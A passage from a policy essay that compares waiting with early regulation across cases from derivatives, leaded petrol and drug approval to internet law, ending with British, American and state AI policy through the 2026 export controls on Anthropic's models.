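Recent practice has moved further from the test that Reagan and Clinton adopted. OIRA was still reviewing rules under Clinton's order in August 2026, as OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* shows. But Trump's order of January 2025 also requires agencies, for each new rule, to identify ten existing rules for repeal and to offset the new rule's costs. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) argue that this effectively makes agencies compare a rule's costs with savings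 from other rules instead of with its benefits. Under Trump's order, the battery standard would need $20 million of savings from other rules even after the fires had started.

They also describe an EPA rule of January 2026 on emissions from gas turbines. The agency declined to put a monetary value on the health benefits because the estimates were uncertain, even though scientists have studied the pollutant involved for decades. It still reported the costs and savings to businesses. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) promised to reduce officials' reliance on benefit-cost ratios, which could help proposals whose benefits are hard to price.

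### The 1997 framework for the internet

The Clinton administration argued much more directly for waiting when it turned to online commerce. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which Clinton released in July 1997, has five principles. The private sector should lead, and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where government must be involved, it should support a simple and predictable legal environment for commerce. Governments should recognise that the internet is unusual and that rules made for telephones and broadcasting may not fit it. Finally, the legal framework should be consistent across the world.

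The administration expected competition to produce better and cheaper services and feared that regulation would raise their cost, two reasons familiar from Hayek and Stigler. The White House also argued that business models were changing so quickly that attempts to regulate them would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if the rules were specific to one technology.

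The argument from speed is a good reason to write laws in general terms, since a general ban on fraud can outlast any particular payment system, but it is a less convincing reason for delay. If the technology keeps changing at the same pace, a law Congress starts writing five years later will be outdated too. Waiting helps only if the technology stabilizes in the meantime or officials learn something that will still apply as it changes.

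The administration's approach to electronic payments shows how it expected that learning to happen. Firms were experimenting with stored-value cards and other kinds of electronic money, and officials thought it would be hard to make policy that was "both timely and appropriate", so for the time being they rejected prescriptive rules and preferred to monitor the experiments case by case. They admitted that, in the longer term, markets and industry self-regulation "may not fully address all issues", and that government might have to act to keep payment systems sound, protect consumers or help the police.

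This is a reasonable form of wait-and-see, because somebody is watching and has said in advance what might go wrong. It would have been stronger if the administration had named a date or level of losses at which rules should replace monitoring. Without one, a later official could always decide to monitor for longer. The administration applied similar reasoning to privacy, supporting self-regulation and promising to work on the concerns that self-regulation didn't resolve. In 2000 it also supported a law that kept most privately traded financial derivatives largely unregulated.

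The administration did want governments to act early in some areas. It called for uniform rules on electronic contracts and the ratification of new copyright treaties, both of which would help firms to trade. It also wanted governments to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Officials understood that an early mistake could become permanent because some people would profit from it. They applied this reasoning to tariffs, but it is just as true of a business that depends on collecting personal data. As in the competitive order of the first neoliberals, the state was to build the legal framework of the market in advance. But Simons and the Friedman of 1951 would also have wanted early rules to stop firms from dominating the market.

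### Section 230 as an early law

A year earlier, Congress had passed Section 230 as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. People often cite it as an example of leaving the internet alone. It bars courts from treating a website or internet provider as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects firms that remove offensive material in good faith.

Congress was responding to two court rulings that gave online services a reason not to moderate content at all. In 1991 a federal court ruled that the online service CompuServe, which did not review its content, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter. In 1995 a New York court ruled that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, largely because it did moderate its message boards. Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to remove that disincentive.

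Congress therefore acted early, when most Americans had never been online, and it restricted liability, an ex post instrument. Shavell's analysis implies that waiting is safer when firms expect to pay for the harm they cause. Section 230 largely removed that expectation for harm from users' posts, although it kept exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection applied even after a victim had told the service about a defamatory post. Users remained liable for what they posted, but they are often anonymous or unable to pay.

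The law's defenders answer that no site can check millions of posts, so ordinary publisher liability would have forced many sites to delete anything risky or stop accepting posts. Jeff Kosseff's history of the law, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), credits it with making much of the modern internet possible. The defenders have a strong argument against treating websites like newspapers, but it does not rule out a narrower duty. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed in 2017 that only services taking reasonable steps against unlawful uses should keep the protection. Congress could have included such a condition in 1996, before large companies had built their businesses under a law without one.

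### How the outlook crossed party lines

Historians disagree about why Democrats adopted so much of this programme. In *The Rise and Fall of the Neoliberal Order* (2022), Gary Gerstle argues that a set of ideas becomes a "political order" when the opposing party accepts it. Dwight Eisenhower accepted Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and Clinton accepted Reagan's faith in free markets. Gerstle treats the Telecommunications Act as one of the main examples. He also thinks that neoliberalism appealed to parts of the left that had come to see large bureaucracies as a threat to personal freedom, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union removed a reason for business to compromise with labour.

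In *Thinking like an Economist* (2022), the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman attributes the change to a style of reasoning that two groups of economists brought into government from the 1960s. One group came from the RAND Corporation and introduced cost-benefit methods to the Pentagon and then to social programmes. The other studied industries and wanted antitrust and regulation to serve efficiency. Many of these economists were Democrats, and their methods stayed in use in policy offices and university courses after the politicians who had hired the economists left. Berman argues that this made it harder for Democrats to defend a policy on grounds of rights or equality, while Republicans felt freer to ignore economists when it suited them.

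Other historians doubt that the break was so sharp or that Democrats simply gave way. Lily Geismer's *Left Behind* (2022) presents Clinton's wing of the party as sincere believers in using markets to help the poor, with ideas of their own. Brent Cebul's *Illusions of Progress* (2023) traces liberals' reliance on business to the New Deal, which makes a separate neoliberal order harder to identify. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in a review of Berman's book that economists have far less power than it suggests.

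Airline deregulation supports part of each account, since Kennedy wanted lower fares for consumers and Kahn supplied the economics. Berman's explanation seems to fit the executive orders better, because they spread a method that officials could use for or against a rule. Gerstle's is a closer fit for the 1997 framework, which based its case for restraint on confidence in markets and the speed of the technology. Its five principles did not include comparing the costs and benefits of waiting.

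## The record of waiting and of acting early, 1962 to 2022

Governments have made serious mistakes both by waiting and by regulating early, and nobody has a reliable count of either. Individual cases are better evidence of why a policy went wrong than of how often such mistakes happen. In some of the worst cases of waiting, officials who wanted evidence of harm before acting did little to collect it, or gave up the power to act on it.

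### Derivatives before the financial crisis

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. A company with a floating-rate loan may agree with a bank to swap its interest payments for fixed ones. If the loan is for $100 million, the swap's "notional amount" is $100 million, but the two sides exchange only the difference between the interest payments, perhaps $1 million a year. Firms trade some derivatives on exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the exchanges, exempted many private contracts from most of its rules in January 1993.

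By 1998 the agency's chair, Brooksley Born, wanted to know whether the exemption still made sense. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) requested comments on whether dealers should have to register, hold capital or report their trades, and whether self-regulation might be enough. Officials wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind". Any new restriction would need another round of comments and would apply only to contracts made afterwards. The officials had some reason to ask, because the notional amount of the main types of contract had grown by 154% in two and a half years, to $28.7 trillion, and Congress's audit office had identified 360 substantial losses among users.

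The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly on the day the request came out. They feared that raising the question would cast doubt on existing contracts, since a court might decide that a swap was a futures contract, which the law required people to trade on an exchange. The losing side could then refuse to pay. The worry was reasonable, but Congress could have addressed it by confirming that existing contracts were valid. Instead, the three asked Congress to stop the CFTC from making new rules. Born (1998) warned in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that the proposed bill would prevent the agency from acting even in an emergency.

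Two months later, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted on derivatives with a notional amount of $1.25 trillion, which it had acquired on less than $5 billion of capital. Born (2011) recounts in *Foreword* that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that the fund's failure would endanger the financial system, and arranged for fourteen of the fund's trading partners to rescue it. Congress still passed the moratorium a few weeks later.

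In November 1999 the heads of the four agencies, including Born's successor, recommended a permanent policy in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, a report of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. They found "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulating swaps between two sophisticated parties under the commodities law. They argued that banks and large companies did not need the protection small investors did, and that nobody was likely to manipulate interest rates by trading swaps. Most dealers already had a federal supervisor of some kind. The group did not want to burden new electronic trading systems with an "anticipatory" legal structure that might not suit them later. It promised to keep monitoring the market and accepted that regulation might become necessary.

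This is a serious argument for waiting, but it mostly concerns harm to the people who sign the contracts. If a large dealer collapses, it can also bring down firms that never traded with it, and this externality exists however sophisticated the dealer's customers are. The group knew about this danger and wanted to remove legal obstacles to clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and absorb the loss if one defaults. But it proposed only to permit clearing, and a dealer has too little reason to pay to protect firms it doesn't trade with.

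In December 2000 Congress largely followed the group's advice. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act took most of the private market out of the CFTC's jurisdiction and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to it. This went further than waiting, because a waiting agency can still collect information and write a rule when it sees trouble, whereas the CFTC now needed a new act of Congress to do either. In terms of the earlier two-period example, Congress had reduced what it would learn in the first period and made it harder to act in the second.

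### What happened to the market

The notional amount of private derivatives grew sevenfold, from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to a peak of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. The first figure comes from *Derivatives markets*, a survey by Jeanneau (2001) for the Bank for International Settlements. Born takes the second from the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, on which she served.

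These totals greatly exaggerate the money at risk. The cost of replacing every contract at market prices was only $3.2 trillion at the end of 2000, and about $20 trillion in mid-2008. Most of the contracts also had little to do with the crisis. The dangerous ones were credit default swaps, in which a seller collects regular premiums and promises to pay if a borrower defaults. They made up less than a tenth of the notional total in 2008. In 2001 Jeanneau noted that credit derivatives were reportedly growing fast but that the survey did not identify them separately, so anyone monitoring the market with these figures could not have seen the dangerous contracts.

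The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities. It set aside no reserves and did not hedge, because it believed it would never have to pay. When house prices fell and its customers demanded collateral, AIG could not provide it, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to keep its collapse from spreading. Dealers had also used these swaps to create securities that were bets on other people's mortgages, so one bad loan could cause losses several times over.

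Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, testified to a House committee in October 2008. Asked whether he had been wrong to oppose regulation, he answered "partially", according to a transcript published by The Washington Times (2008). He said he had found "a flaw" in his model of how the world works. He had presumed that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. He still thought derivatives other than credit default swaps were working well. He also said that when the main debate began in 1999, the only derivatives in existence covered interest rates and currencies. This was wrong, since the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, of which he was a member, had referred to credit swaps in its 1999 report.

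His admission also covered only part of the problem. Even a bank that protected its shareholders perfectly would have no reason to consider the losses its failure would cause others. Economists could have predicted this in 1998 without waiting for a bank to misjudge its own interests.

### Whether derivatives caused the crisis

The inquiry commission's majority called the act of 2000 "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Three of the commission's Republican members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), disagreed. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, they listed ten essential causes, beginning with large inflows of cheap credit from countries with large savings. They put much of the blame on banks that held too little capital, relied on overnight borrowing and had all made similar bets on housing. They thought derivatives unrelated to credit played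 no meaningful part. A fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed government housing policy, which he said pushed the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to lower their standards.

The three dissenters' best evidence is that Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and that large banks failed in European countries, some of which had stricter rules than the United States. An American law cannot easily explain these events. They also count against Wallison's argument, because American housing policy did not apply in Spain.

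But the dissenters did not clear derivatives entirely. Hennessey and colleagues attributed AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation, and one of their ten causes is the fear that a firm's collapse would spread to those it had traded with. An analysis from the Cato Institute similarly gives derivatives a minor role "excepting the failure and bailout of AIG", but AIG is a large exception. Without the act of 2000, there would probably still have been a housing crash and a banking crisis. The panic of September 2008 would probably have been less severe if somebody had known who owed what to whom, though nobody can say how much. Born had only asked questions in 1998, and the CFTC might have responded with weak rules or none.

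Mortgage lending may be a better example of the harm waiting can do, because a 1994 law already allowed the Federal Reserve to restrict abusive lending by any mortgage lender in the country. Consumer groups and the Fed's own staff reported that lenders were ignoring borrowers' ability to repay, and one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, pressed for action. The Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, later told the inquiry that the mindset was to leave policing to the market "unless there already is an identified problem", as Born quotes him. People had by then identified the problem repeatedly, but officials who expect markets to correct themselves can keep deciding that the evidence is insufficient.

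### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

The chemist Thomas Midgley helped to introduce two substances that became standard examples of late regulation. In 1921 he discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and a few years later he helped to develop Freon, the first of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and later spray cans.

In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and public health experts warned that exhaust from leaded petrol might slowly poison the public. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, replied that people should give up leaded petrol only on the basis of facts, not opinions. In 1926 a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban but warned that wider use might create new dangers, and it asked the government to keep studying them. The government did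 not fund the work, and the industry paid for most American research on the subject until the 1960s, as tobacco companies later did with smoking. This is an example of Arrow's problem, because the firms with the most reason to study leaded petrol would not gain from publicising bad results.

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the new catalytic converters. Between the late 1970s and 1991 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

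Governments acted relatively early on CFCs. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed a hole in the ozone layer. British scientists reported one over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were the cause. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved.

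The protocol is therefore an example of late action only if the delay is measured from Midgley's invention of Freon. It also illustrates the two irreversibilities, because the rule was much easier to undo than the harm. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so a United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would recover only around 2066. Without any controls, according to a NASA-led simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by about that time.

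In both cases the cost of switching was bearable. The alternatives were more expensive at the time, but Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that regulation encouraged both their adoption and research to improve them. Gans contrasts these cases with nuclear power, where the US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for submarines led private companies to develop the same design. Heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer, but by the time people worried about safety, light-water reactors were far ahead.

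### Counting false alarms

Examples like lead would be a poor guide if governments had often regulated harmless things. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of regulating a minor or non-existent risk and concluded that only four were false alarms. One was the swine flu of 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not occur in humans. The other two were food irradiation and a maize disease.

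This is useful evidence that critics of precaution have often chosen bad examples, but it does not mean that 95% of early regulation is justified. To measure that share, researchers would have to list all the precautionary rules governments had adopted, including those nobody complained about, and find out how many addressed a real danger.

Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also favours precaution. They put many of the 88 cases in a category where "the jury is still out" and did not count these as false alarms. Others involved no regulation. In another group, the rule had reduced one risk but increased another, which can be a bad mistake even if the first risk was real. A rule can also cost far more than the harm it prevents without being a false alarm by their definition. And if people can learn whether a product is harmful only by using it, a ban on a harmless one leaves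 its case permanently undecided.

### Drug approval after thalidomide

Drug regulation provides better data on the drawbacks of caution. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children before the company withdrew it in 1961. A 1938 US law already required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the American applicant for better evidence, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. About 17 American children were born with the defects, mostly because their mothers had obtained the drug abroad or in trials.

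Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman examined the results in a 1973 paper. Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market, Peltzman estimated that the number would hardly have fallen without the law. He also found little sign that drugs introduced after the law were more effective on average than earlier ones. He put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

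Peltzman criticised the proof-of-effectiveness requirement that Congress added after the thalidomide disaster. A safety rule already in force had kept the drug out of American pharmacies, so the thalidomide case does not refute his criticism. Legislators commonly add rules after a disaster because they are under pressure to do something, even if the existing rule has worked.

But the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had not passed the same law. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, regulation still roughly halved the productivity of American research. Peltzman's finding about effectiveness looks weaker. When the government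 later reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged roughly 1,050 ineffective. Patients had been paying for those products, and some had presumably gone without a treatment that worked.

### Privacy law and medical implants

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires firms to have a legal basis for using personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to be withdrawn, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

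The losses may be smaller than this suggests. Many of the apps that left had few users, and some may have left because their developers could not make money without collecting data that users would rather have kept private. Janssen and colleagues did not put a value on privacy. On the small apps, they reply persuasively that nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. Hayek made the same argument about discovery, and their data support it. But GDPR is not a case of acting early, because app stores were already ten years old and the industry had built itself around free access to personal data. Some of the losses may therefore come from having waited.

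Liability can deter innovation too. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small Texas company, Vitek, began to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, which made it judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, so the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent heavily on its defence, and DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices and found a 35% fall in implant patents. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites this finding as a warning about the effects of legal uncertainty on AI.

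Patents are an imperfect measure of useful devices, but the comparison is unusually good because the scare affected implants much more than other equipment made by similar companies. The evidence weakens the idea that a government can wait without reducing innovation as long as courts are open. It does not favour licensing over liability. The problem was uncertainty about who would have to pay, and Congress reduced that uncertainty in 1998 by protecting most suppliers of raw materials from such lawsuits.

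### The internet as a mixed case

Supporters of restraint often cite the internet, which the Clinton administration's 1997 framework left mainly to the private sector. About 2% of the world's people were online that year, and about 66% by 2022. American companies came to dominate search, social media and online retail, and official statisticians put the digital economy at a tenth of US output in 2022.

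It is hard to tell how much of this was due to light regulation. Europe adopted a general data protection law in 1995, and roughly nine in ten Europeans now use the internet, about the same share as in the United States. However, few of the largest internet companies are European. Stricter privacy law may be one reason, but Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided by language.

The framework had relied on self-regulation for privacy. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed a random sample of websites and found that only 20% of those collecting personal data even partly followed its four basic principles, such as telling visitors what they collected and keeping it secure. The Commission asked Congress for a law. Its next chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress had passed no general privacy law by 2022. In this case officials monitored the market and found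 the failure early, but nothing obliged anyone to act. In 2018 Facebook disclosed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on up to 87 million of its users.

It is harder to say whether social media has done more good than harm. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 elections. These people became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but also knew less about the news. Yet the typical user had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for that time. Facebook therefore looks very beneficial if economists measure its value by the payment users wanted, but slightly harmful if they measure it by how users said they felt.

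Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found stronger evidence of harm in 2022. Facebook had opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges that did not. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. The surveys they used dated from the years of the rollout, so a government could have commissioned much the same study by about 2007, when Facebook had tens of millions of users instead of billions. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) observes that there is now no simple regulatory remedy for social media's effects on children because the platforms are everywhere, and recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit harm.

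### What these cases can prove

People remember disasters and forget the products that turned out to be harmless. Suppose a government waits to regulate 100 new products. Five of them each do 100 units of damage, and the other 95 each produce 10 units of benefit. Waiting has produced a net gain of 950 − 500 = 450, but a historian who studies only the five famous cases will find a loss of 500.

If the government had instead regulated all 100 early, preventing all five disasters but also discouraging *m* of the good products, the gain would have been 10 × (95 − *m*), which is more than 450 as long as *m* is below 50. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on *m*, but nobody can count inventions that were never made. Peltzman, and later Galasso and Luo, could estimate something like it only because they studied industries with long records of new drugs and patents.

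Even the best comparisons are imperfect. Britain was changing its own drug regulation during the 1960s, and European banks held American mortgage securities, so neither Britain nor Europe shows exactly what would have happened in America under different rules. The studies also measure different things. Peltzman tried to weigh costs against benefits, but Janssen and colleagues left out the value of privacy, and McFarland and colleagues left out whatever drivers gained from better engines. An average of their results would therefore not be meaningful.

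A single case can still disprove a general claim. AIG's failure shows that sophisticated parties can endanger people outside the contract, and the fall in implant patents shows that relying on the courts can discourage innovation too. The cases also give some support to a narrower criticism of waiting. With lead, credit derivatives and Facebook, collecting better information early would have cost very little compared with either a ban or the eventual damage. All three are remembered because they went badly, so they cannot show how often such information would have been worth having. But a survey or a reporting rule costs little enough that it would not need to be useful very often to be worthwhile.

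## Wait-and-see in AI policy, 2016 to December 2026

Britain and the United States have favoured restraint in regulating AI for most of the past decade, but in different ways, and only some of what they did counts as waiting. Britain put off legislation while paying scientists to test AI models. The American government cancelled a reporting rule in 2025, tried to stop the states from legislating, and in 2026 began to restrict particular models without publishing any rules.

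### Permissionless innovation

The Mercatus Center published the best-known early argument for leaving AI alone. Adam Thierer, then a researcher there, released the second edition of his book *Permissionless Innovation* in 2016. He and two colleagues then applied its argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017). They offered policymakers a choice between the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation, under which officials allow experiments by default and deal with problems later, "if they develop at all".

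The default has an exception for when someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. As worded, the exception does not require harm to have occurred, so the doctrine amounts to wait-and-see only if officials are persuaded by nothing less than actual harm.

In their Mercatus paper, Thierer and his two colleagues were mainly worried about discrimination rules. A 2016 White House report had proposed "equal opportunity by design", under which programmers would guard against bias from the start of their work. Thierer and his colleagues warned that developers might end up needing constant permission from several regulators, which would hold back tools that could reduce inequality. They were also uneasy about strict liability, so they did not simply want to leave harm to the courts.

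They asked policymakers to be humble about predicting where AI would go, but also predicted that most AI in the next few decades would "likely remain weak and highly specialized". Five years later ChatGPT was answering questions on almost any subject. The error weakens the case for waiting, because waiting is much safer with a spam filter than with a system that can do many kinds of work. It does not refute the presumption in favour of experiments.

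The first Trump administration gave agencies instructions based on a similar presumption. In November 2020 its Office of Management and Budget told them to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace instead of holding it to an impossibly high standard. Under this test, which is fairer than requiring perfection, a self-driving car had to be safer than a human driver.

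Under this guidance, an agency could still regulate a predicted harm if the benefits justified the costs. Agencies were also asked to publish plans listing their legal powers over AI and the information they were collecting about it. They followed the instruction to hold back much more closely than this instruction to find out what they might be missing. Two years later, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that nearly nine in ten of the agencies they examined had published no such plan.

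### Britain's promised bill

Britain's policy paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply within their own fields. Ministers postponed even a legal duty to have regard to these principles because they wanted to see first how regulators managed without one.

That November the government set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, including some that companies had not yet released. In the earlier two-period example, waiting was worthwhile only if the government learned something in the meantime, and Britain was now funding that learning. In February 2024 ministers accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once its understanding of the risks had matured, but they did not say what findings would show that this had happened.

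Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms but listed no AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation to stay in line with the new Trump administration. By June they wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which delayed it further. The government had published no AI bill by the end of 2025.

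The reported reasons for delay had little to do with evidence of harm. The Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute, kept testing models, but no test result could have triggered a law because the timetable depended on relations with Washington and on a dispute with musicians and publishers. Parliament did act where harm was already plain, making it a crime in 2025 to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent.

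### The American order of 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many. Cloud companies also had to report foreign customers who trained large models. The government gained no power to block a release. The Center for American Progress considers both requirements small compared with what Trump's administration did in 2026.

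Biden's order was an early rule that mostly produced information, so it was compatible with waiting to see whether stricter rules were necessary. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. According to Loesel's *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026), Trump counted the requirement to share test results among his predecessor's most "radical practices" and thought it threatened the American lead over China.

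Under voluntary agreements, the National Institute of Standards and Technology still received major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. But these agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish test results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. A company with something to hide could decline to sign one. Repealing the order saved companies some paperwork but left officials more dependent on what developers chose to show them. Congress had done something similar with private derivatives in 2000.

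### California and the attempt to stop the states

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

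Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts to recommend something better. Newsom was arguing about which rule to adopt, although people often describe the veto as a victory for wait-and-see, and California did go another year without a rule.

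In Congress, opponents of state AI regulation tried to force the states to wait. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, in a large budget bill. Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, had proposed such a "learning period" in 2024. The name echoes the restriction on safety rules for private spaceflight, and supporters also pointed to Clinton's treatment of the early internet. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

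Supporters of the moratorium reasonably complained about the cost of complying with fifty different laws. But the moratorium did not ensure that anyone would learn during the learning period. It did not require developers to report accidents, and it would have prevented states from trying different rules, which is one of the few ways to find out what a rule costs. Hayek's argument for discovery by trial also applies to laws, provided that a failed law is easy to repeal.

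Several states then legislated. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and New York and Illinois followed.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
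| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under all of these laws a company largely writes its own safety framework, so a careless developer can comply with a framework that commits it to little. The laws apply before harm occurs, but they restrict models far less than SB 1047 would have. They mainly produce information, which partly replaces the federal reports that Trump cancelled.

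The administration continued to oppose state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state laws while creating a federal framework. That is a better bargain than the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return.

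### The United States in 2026

The federal government's restraint did not last. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

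On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The director of the National Security Agency was to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

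Nobody had reported a disaster caused by Mythos, so officials were responding to a predicted harm. But the scheme was voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail the tests could opt out. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the framework for a workable system and that its flaw was not making that system mandatory.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did use compulsion. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and a related public model, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

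The letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the method used to find a few minor, known flaws, and claimed that other public models could find them too. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable protected nobody, since an attacker could have switched to a rival model. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Anthropic also feared that applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

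Commerce restored access for some trusted partners two weeks later and lifted the controls at the end of June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

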